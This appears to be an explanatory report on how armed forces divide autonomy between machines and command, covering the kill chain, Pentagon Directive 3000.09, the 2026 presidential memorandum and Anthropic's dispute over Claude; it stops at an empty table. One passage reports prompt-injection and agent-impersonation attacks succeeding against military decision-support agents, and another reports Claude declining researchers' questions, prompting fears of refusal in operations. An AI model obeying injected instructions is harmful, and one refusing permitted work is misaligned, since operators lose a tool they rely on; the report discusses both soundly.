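# How armed forces divide autonomy between machines and central command

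## Functions, levels of command and degrees of autonomy

In military use, autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without human input. Armed forces have relied for decades on autonomous devices such as autopilots that hold a course and missiles that home in on engine heat. Cheap processors and image recognition have since enabled machines to navigate without satellite signals, recognise a tank under trees, suggest which of forty targets to strike first and, in some weapons, open fire. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Most of those drones become useless once they lose the link to a human operator.

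The same armed forces reserve decisions about whom to fight, how far to escalate and whether to use nuclear weapons for a few senior people. These people direct forces through command and control, meaning the powers, procedures, staffs and communication links they use to do so. Many smaller decisions fall between those left to an autopilot and those reserved for a head of government. Each armed force has to settle which of them a machine may make, which a lieutenant may make, and which must go up the chain of command.

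### The kill chain

Military planners divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One example is a small drone's hunt for a howitzer hidden in a wood ten kilometres behind the front.

To find the gun, the drone flies back and forth over the wood while either a soldier watches the video or image-recognition software flags shapes and heat that resemble a gun barrel. Fixing the gun means establishing what the object is and exactly where it stands. Software can calculate the coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle, and estimate the probability that the object is a howitzer rather than a truck or a plywood decoy. A trained soldier with a map can do the same, more slowly. Artillery crews tend to move soon after firing, so the next step is to track the gun by keeping the camera on it and predicting where it will be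 when a weapon arrives.

The targeting step includes a calculation and a permission. Software can calculate which weapon suits the gun, what else is within the blast radius, and whether this gun matters more than the rocket launcher another drone has just found. The permission comes from a commander with engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire at a target. That commander works under rules of engagement, the orders from higher command on when and against whom troops may use force.

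Engaging means guiding the weapon to the howitzer. A low-flying drone often loses its radio link near the target because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal. With terminal guidance, onboard software steers the drone to the target the pilot has already marked, even if the link fails. The last function is assessment, in which a person, or a program that compares images from before and after the strike, determines whether the howitzer can still fire. If the assessment is wrong, the force may leave a working howitzer in place or waste a second drone on one that is already destroyed.

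According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people. The team has a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software can take over any one of these tasks without changing the others. In Ukraine, target recognition and navigation aids are already routine, but a commander still decides on the strike in a typical mission.

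Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that combine these steps in different ways. Human operators controlled earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone with a built-in warhead, until the final dive. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets and complete the entire mission cycle, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to engage or abort. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy an enemy radar that no person had selected. All of these weapons can fly the final approach themselves, but they differ in who or what supplies the target, which a count of automated steps would not show.

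### Why autonomy belongs to functions

An airliner on autopilot keeps to its route for hours without anyone touching the controls, but people don't generally consider it autonomous. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses this example to show how aviation has automated one function at a time while letting the pilot take back control. The distinction between an autonomous function and an autonomous system is easier to miss in weapons. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call it a common misconception that autonomy in particular functions makes the whole system autonomous. They want anyone who uses the word to specify which functions run on their own, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice.

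The howitzer drone shows why they insist on this. It may navigate entirely by itself, propose targets that a soldier then checks, and be unable to fire unprompted. A seller could call it "fully autonomous" because of its navigation alone, and Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The correct label can also change between sorties, because a unit can change a setting. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) allows for this in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems" and provides for weapons with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. The directive also requires controls that make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform.

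Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, extend this reasoning to command software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to hundreds of drones. They argue that if the test for an autonomous weapon is whether something selects and engages targets, the test should also apply to this software, even though it carries no explosive. The howitzer case gives their argument some support. If a program on a server picks the howitzer as the target and sends a drone to its coordinates, the drone examined alone looks like an ordinary guided weapon, even though no person chose the target. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which leaves open how to classify such a program.

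### Three categories of weapon and the "loop"

The categories most people use come from that directive, number 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under it, many weapons in the more autonomous categories need an extra review by senior officials. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days; the definitions here are from the 2023 version.

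A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 wording was "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can override it. The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classes these supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones.

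Academic writers and journalists more often speak of a loop. A human who must approve each action is in the loop, one who can interrupt is on the loop, and humans are out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without a supervisor.

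The Pentagon's categories match the loop phrases only roughly, because the categories depend on who selected the target and the phrases depend on whether a person can still act. The drone attacking the howitzer is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. But in its last 300 metres, under jamming and with terminal guidance on, the human is out of the loop because nobody can call it back. An operator who watches a system that fires two seconds after detection is on the loop according to the manual, but in practice can hardly intervene. Even when a person must approve an action, they may exercise little judgement. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on command doctrine, cites studies in which operators under pressure often followed a machine's recommendation without critical review, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

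The phrase "specific target group" causes a different difficulty, because the Pentagon does not specify how narrow the group must be. The department's own examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and the repeated "particular" suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad. An example in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected them. An artillery battery that fires and drives off poses the same problem several times a day. If "group" is read loosely enough, a weapon classed as semi-autonomous can function as an autonomous one.

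### Levels of war and styles of command

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. The tactical level is the single engagement, the operational level is the campaign in a theatre, and the strategic level concerns the political aims of the war and the decisions that can widen or end it. Whether to hit a particular howitzer is a tactical decision. Whether to use the month's drones on howitzers or on the fuel depots behind them is an operational one. If the howitzer stands across the border of a country that has so far stayed out of the war, hitting it becomes a strategic decision, even with the same drone, pilot and explosive. Software that recognises howitzers perfectly cannot tell from the image that hitting this one would start a second war, so someone has to include the border in its instructions beforehand.

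Armed forces also use software differently at each level of command. At the tactical level, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, it fuses sensor data, recognises targets and classifies threats within tight time limits, often on board the vehicle. Operational staffs use it to allocate units and model the enemy's next moves. Strategic analysts use it to look for patterns across political, economic and military indicators, where speed matters less.

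Armed forces also differ in how far down the ranks they delegate decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this range in terms of who holds decision rights. In a fully centralised force, one person or a few people hold them all, while in a fully decentralised force everyone holds them equally. Real forces mostly mix the two. The Australian doctrine quoted in the paper also distinguishes command from control. Command means deciding and leading, and it carries responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other units do, used to ensure that they carry out their orders.

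Air forces often describe their approach as centralised control with decentralised execution. One senior commander decides which targets matter and where the aircraft go, because aircraft are scarce and can reach a whole theatre. The crews work out how to fly the mission. Visser summarises Australian air doctrine as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, an arrangement that works only if everyone understands what the commander is trying to achieve.

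Mission command goes further, because the superior states only the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses how to act. It grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when distance and speed had made it impossible to run a battle from the centre, and NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command. Modern networks make central control partly possible again, so generals are tempted to direct platoons. Writers on doctrine often treat mission command and "centralised control, decentralised execution" as the same thing. The article on decision-making argues that this makes the phrase meaningless, since subordinates carry out the plan even in the rigid Russian system. In its view, the centre should keep control of the intent and as little else as possible.

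### A subordinate that knows only its instructions

The Australian Defence Force defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel whose lectures shaped much modern thinking on the speed of decisions, thought the written part of intent mattered less than the unwritten part. He said the secret of the German command system lay in "what's unstated or not communicated to one another". Officers who had trained together could leave most things out of an order, which saved time.

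Suppose a brigade commander orders a captain to silence the guns shelling a town before a relief convoy arrives at dusk. The captain finds that the crews have fled and families from the town are sheltering beside the guns. The order does not cover this, but the captain can still work out that its purpose was to protect the town, that this no longer requires an attack, and that the commander would be appalled by one. A drone given the same task has instructions that specify a class of target, an area and a period of hours. An abandoned howitzer inside the area before dusk meets all these conditions, so the drone attacks unless someone anticipated this case.

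A person therefore has to write down for the machine whatever a commander could leave unsaid to the captain: the boundaries, the hours, the kinds of target, the conditions for breaking off, and what to do when the link fails. This is called pre-delegation, which means giving permission in advance to act if stated conditions hold. Pentagon policy requires limits of this sort. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone under heavy jamming cannot get that input, so it must stop.

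Visser compares human and machine subordinates in a hypothetical mission. Two F-35 fighters lose contact with headquarters on their way to strike a hardened building with cruise missiles. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders, and decide to continue by a safer route. After release, the missiles refine their own approach and aim point. Both the pilots and the missiles are acting without supervision at that stage, but only the pilots could have decided to turn back.

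A machine operates under a limited form of mission command, with wide freedom over route, timing and aiming but none over the purpose of the order. It resembles a subordinate in a highly centralised army who follows a detailed plan, except that no superior can correct the plan once the communications link is lost. Because a court cannot punish a drone as it could a captain who misreads an order, blame must fall on whoever launched the drone, set its limits or approved its design.

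Specialists disagree about how far this should restrict the machine. Annett and Giordano hold that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh consequences morally. They conclude that people must be able to monitor, redirect or stop a machine at every level. They would give machines more latitude in sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. They accept that this takes time but think it leads to better discernment. Hepworth and colleagues regard such close control as micromanagement that wastes capable machines. They propose that people should increasingly command machines as they command soldiers, through intent and limits. Yet when they assess whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on the machine's role and the people around it.

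Annett and Giordano mostly assert this incapacity rather than demonstrate it, and the works they cite date from 2020. Programs that handle ordinary language have improved greatly since then, and one might well parse the brigade commander's order correctly. Boyd's point still holds, because the captain relied on things the order did not contain. The case for commanding machines like soldiers is strongest where a task's purpose is simple enough to write out in full, and weakest near civilians and borders.

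### A permission scheme for the Brazilian armed forces

Few public documents set out, level by level, what software may do. One is *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, by Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), from Brazil's aeronautical engineering institute, ITA. It describes a decision-support system that sorts data and proposes plans but does not itself apply force. The software would be "agentic", meaning it can plan several steps, query databases and use other programs until it reaches a goal. Its degree of autonomy would depend on the kind of work it is doing.

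| Kind of work | Data within reach | What the software may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, finance and maintenance records | Query and combine data with the greatest freedom; write reports | Every action that affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios only | All decisions, which stay with general officers and the Ministry of Defence |
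| Operational | Command-and-control data for the theatre | Correlate data and propose courses of action | Approval, by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Potentially live sensor data from one platform or unit | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | Direct control of any action that affects weapons |

This scheme gives software less autonomy where a mistake could do more harm. An error in a spare-parts report does little damage, so the software has free access to those records. At the tactical level, it can access the most urgent data but has the least freedom to act on it, and a human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. The scheme is stricter than current practice with many weapons already in service, some of which steer themselves onto a target or fire under supervision.

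Part of the strictness is for security rather than command. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attackers impersonated one software agent to another, or slipped malicious instructions into the material the agents exchanged, and succeeded in up to 100 percent of attempts where safeguards were inadequate. They also cite evidence that agents built on language models make more errors as a task gets longer. Requiring human approval limits the damage from both deceived and mistaken agents, provided the human has time to review the decision.

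Comparing this scheme with a ship's missile battery or a nuclear command post takes a common set of questions. Annett and Giordano's demand for named functions and stated limits supplies part of it, and the rest concerns people, cost and evidence:

1. Which functions run without a human?
2. Who keeps which decision?
3. What limits do people set beforehand?
4. What does keeping the decision cost in speed or effect?
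5. What happened when combat, an accident or an exercise tested the arrangement?

The Brazilian proposal describes functions, decisions and limits in detail. To assess its drawbacks, Braga and colleagues want to run a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and record how long approval takes at the gate and how often people overrule the software. They have not yet built the prototype, so there are no test results.

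## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023. The directive is best known for defining semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but most of its text covers which officials must agree before a weapon may choose its own targets and what evidence they must see first.

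### What the directive covers

The directive binds the armed services, the regional commands and every other body inside the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. It applies to a weapon from design through testing to use in combat, whether or not its force is lethal. It does not bind other agencies, so it would not cover a drone operated by the CIA.

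The directive also excludes several kinds of equipment. Some exclusions are obvious, since an unguided bomb has no autonomy to regulate and a soldier steers a wire-guided missile all the way to its target. The more important exclusions include mines, even though they explode without any human decision at that moment. They also include autonomous cyber capabilities, even though a program that spreads through a network and picks which machines to disable has much in common with a drone that picks which tanks to hit. Unarmed vehicles and aircraft are excluded too, however autonomous they are.

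### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment.

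The wording also leaves open when a person has to exercise this judgement. Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting drone into an area where, according to good intelligence, only enemy air-defence radars are transmitting, and the drone picks one of several radars by itself. The commander has already judged the type of target, the area and the risk to bystanders. The department could consider that level of judgement appropriate, or it could require an operator to confirm each radar. Both arrangements fit the phrase, so the phrase alone does not determine whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

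The directive requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show operators the state of the system and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had adequate training, and lawyers must check the weapon against the law of war. When engineers later change the software, they must test it again to make sure the safety features still work.

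The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. Whoever approves a weapon therefore also decides, in effect, how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless an autonomous weapon falls under one of a few exemptions, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group drawn from the department's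 legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff offices advises them.

At the first review, the officials look mostly at designs and plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow human judgement, that it will stay within its commander's limits of time and area, and that its way of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. By the second review, tests must have shown, for instance, that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail.

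Formal development starts fairly late, in smaller programmes only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build and try out a machine that selects its own targets before anyone has to ask the three officials. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype on a real operation does, however the service bought it.

The table applies the rules to some typical weapons.

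| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that strikes only the tank its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised missile battery that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or a staffed base | No | It defends people nearby against equipment, in attacks that come fast or in large numbers |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vehicle against equipment |
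| Device that disables enemy equipment by itself without physical force | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes, twice | It selects its own targets |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets around a base | Yes, twice | The defensive exemptions cover equipment only |

The defensive exemptions exist because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. An incoming missile is also unlikely to be mistaken for a civilian. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials should record why they consider each one exempt.

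The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is newer and looser. Weapons defending crewed ships and bases are exempt only against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences, but the clause on uncrewed vehicles omits this condition. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, that the 2023 text had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Such a robot does not need the senior review if it fires in self-defence, under supervision, and only at equipment.

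Semi-autonomous weapons can also avoid the review, but the directive defines them more strictly than its critics sometimes assume. The glossary excludes a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, from the term "specific target group". An operator who tells a drone to hit any tank of one model has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. It is unclear what happens when a selected formation scatters. A weapon also doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

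An approved weapon has to go back to the three officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial, which makes the rule awkward to apply to drones whose software may change every few weeks.

### A rule about who may approve

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Its flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field a system, but this applies only if reviewers have refused approval. A drone that hunts individual soldiers without supervision would have to pass both reviews and a legal examination, but the directive does not rule it out in advance. Separately from the directive, the law of war may forbid a particular weapon or a particular use of it.

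The directive restricts who may hand the choice of target to a machine. A theatre commander cannot modify an approved weapon, or use it in a new autonomous role, without new approval from Washington. Washington thus keeps tight control over the decision to delegate, even though it may delegate broadly. Once officials have approved the weapon, a fairly junior commander may be allowed to launch it under the applicable rules of engagement.

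In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause covers the senior review and its criteria. It does not mention the general requirements on human judgement, testing and legality, which appear elsewhere in the directive and so presumably still apply. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, so waivers could become routine in a long war.

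Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Lawfare also saw little change in substance but welcomed the clearer account of which systems need more scrutiny. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, saw the new version as a way to help bring such weapons into the arsenal.

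The Pentagon presented the update as a safety measure. Hicks said in a statement carried by GovCon Wire that it would help the United States remain the leader in safety and in developing and deploying new systems. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the requests for review, told Breaking Defense (*DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023) that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way.

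These replies address accidents and misunderstandings, but not the objection that a machine should not choose to kill a person even when it works as intended. Human Rights Watch was right that the directive leaves open the possibility of a machine making that choice. How strict the reviews are in practice is harder to judge. Nine months after the update, DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss them, so outsiders could not tell how many weapons the officials had approved, refused or delayed.

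### Weapons used below their technical ability

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, run on its Lattice software, which lets several of them find and attack targets together under one operator. Anduril has marketed them with the operator on the loop, but its chief executive says that in practice the operator stays in the loop for each attack. If the company's account of the drones is accurate, their users have chosen tighter human control than the drones require.

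The Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, is weaker evidence for the same point. Its early versions had terminal guidance, but a pilot controlled most of the flight. This limited only the weapon's autonomy in flying, because a person would have picked the target even if operators had made full use of the guidance.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is policy and how much reflects technical weakness. A limit is policy if the force could lift it with an order or a change of setting and the weapon would work about as well. If lifting it would lead to more wrong hits, the limit is at least partly technical. According to Just Security, the policies often stem from remaining weaknesses, including hacking and unforeseen interactions with the environment. The Altius may require approval because officers want a person to make the decision, or because its recognition software still confuses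 tractors with tanks. Marketing material and an interview with the manufacturer are not enough to tell which, but published error rates with and without the operator would help.

The review procedure may give manufacturers in a hurry another reason to keep the operator's approval step, regardless of how good the software is. A weapon that always needs this approval can skip both senior reviews.

Whether policy restrains a weapon also depends on who uses it. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. But a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as an autonomous weapon, which STM disputes.

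Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and that the natural reading of the directive was that the military does not currently authorise any. The directive's text supports the narrower conclusion that such a weapon would need approval or a waiver. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an NDTV article, quotes a Pentagon official who went further in June 2026 and said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same article reports that revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it.

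### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The new version must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing what Trump called the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations.

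The 90 days ended on September 3. No updated text had been made public by early December 2026, and the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The 2023 version remains the latest public one.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of the direction. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the secretary could keep, replace or drop the phrase. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised weapon could easily meet that definition, but it would be harder to meet for a drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio link, unless "as needed" allows for gaps in contact. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so parts of the policy may stay secret.

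Responsibility stays with commanders and the heads of agencies. Horowitz, the official who defended the 2023 update, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as is Nguyen. In their assessment, the memorandum places accountability for AI inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Trump applied the same principle to suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

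### The dispute with Anthropic

The supplier clauses came out of a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, decided that the department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the sequence of events from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that he accept the new term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer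 ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's prohibition was stricter than the Pentagon's own rule. The directive allows three officials to approve an autonomous weapon, but the contract would have barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare even after they approved the weapon. The two sides were therefore arguing about whether a supplier may set a limit that the chain of command cannot lift.

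The government's main concern was that the model might refuse to work during an operation. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes how officials cited an agency where the model had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. They warned that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. The concern has some force, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a supplier with a veto has power over the operation without answering to any superior officer.

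Anthropic argued that the government was misusing laws against sabotage to punish the company for its contract terms and public statements. It denied that it was a supply chain risk and disputed that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option. In its petition to the appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Its practical argument was that a customer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can usually buy from someone else without declaring the supplier a danger to national security.

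Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and two courts reached different results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) covered measures well beyond military contracts, including an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The court described the government's record as "slim". On August 27 it struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public speech.

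On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. It also found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

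The factual case against Anthropic was not especially strong. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. But the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's assessment was reasonable, and they gave him considerable latitude on national security. Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons need stricter limits, or whether a supplier should set them.

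The appeals ruling is the latest judgment. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including one by the full court, on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. A win for Anthropic would remove the exclusion under the second law, but the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's terms, and agencies would still have the supplier clauses of NSPM-11 to apply.

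### Whether projects follow the guidelines

If the chain of command alone sets the limits, its internal checks have to work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined some of these checks in a report of October 14, 2026. It surveyed ten officials who work on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects include tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

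KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

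Ten answers cannot represent 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Identifying a risk can also be a sign that a team is doing its job. Most of the officials had at least begun to apply the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo rather than a formal instruction. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's strategy for responsible AI. The survey does not show whether any of the ten projects was an autonomous weapon.

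### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. He announced the plan on September 30, 2026, and created Project Agincourt to prepare it. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for proposing a commander and October 1, 2027, for a first operational capability.

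The command does not exist yet. The president could establish it under existing law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited powers. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as uncertain. Under the November memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

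The plan would centralise much of the purchasing and career planning for drones, while regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems. In an October letter, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's two leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. That could produce better evidence than a paper review, but it is in tension with the directive, which requires evidence on autonomous weapons before they reach combat. The mission statement in the November memo is about building and sustaining uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, and does not mention who would approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

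### British, Australian and UN standards

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time, or only setting its limits beforehand. The American directive does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, whereas British ministers have told Parliament that they do not intend to develop them. But if setting an area and a list of targets counts as human involvement, a British weapon could still operate much like one that the Pentagon calls autonomous.

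Australia told other governments in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life. Lawyers review the design, engineers test it, the forces train its users, and commanders apply rules of engagement and targeting procedures before each use. The American directive has most of these elements but also requires a decision by three named officials, which makes it easier to identify who authorised a particular weapon.

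At the United Nations, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. In its New Agenda for Peace, the UN set the goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security judged in July 2026 that the core goals remained unmet, partly because governments could not agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. That assessment predates the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, so it does not cover the outcome of that year's talks.

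## Air defence: Patriot, Aegis and counter-drone weapons

Armed forces first let machines choose and fire at targets in air defence, decades before governments began to negotiate about autonomous weapons. In the early 1970s, the US Army briefly deployed Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, considers this a reasonable choice in *Patriot Wars* (2017), because a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error.

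Armed forces automated air defence mainly because crews had so little time to react. The task also suited machines because the target is usually another machine heading towards the defenders, radar measures its speed and course well, and the crew stays close to the weapon.

### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 25 km away. The radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, a person needs 20 seconds to check it, and the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. If the missile flies at *v* metres a second and is *d* metres away when the interceptor leaves, they meet *d* × 1,000 / (1,000 + *v*) metres from the ship. These round figures are for illustration and don't describe any particular weapon.

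| Speed of missile | Time to reach the ship | Interception without a human check | Interception after a 20-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
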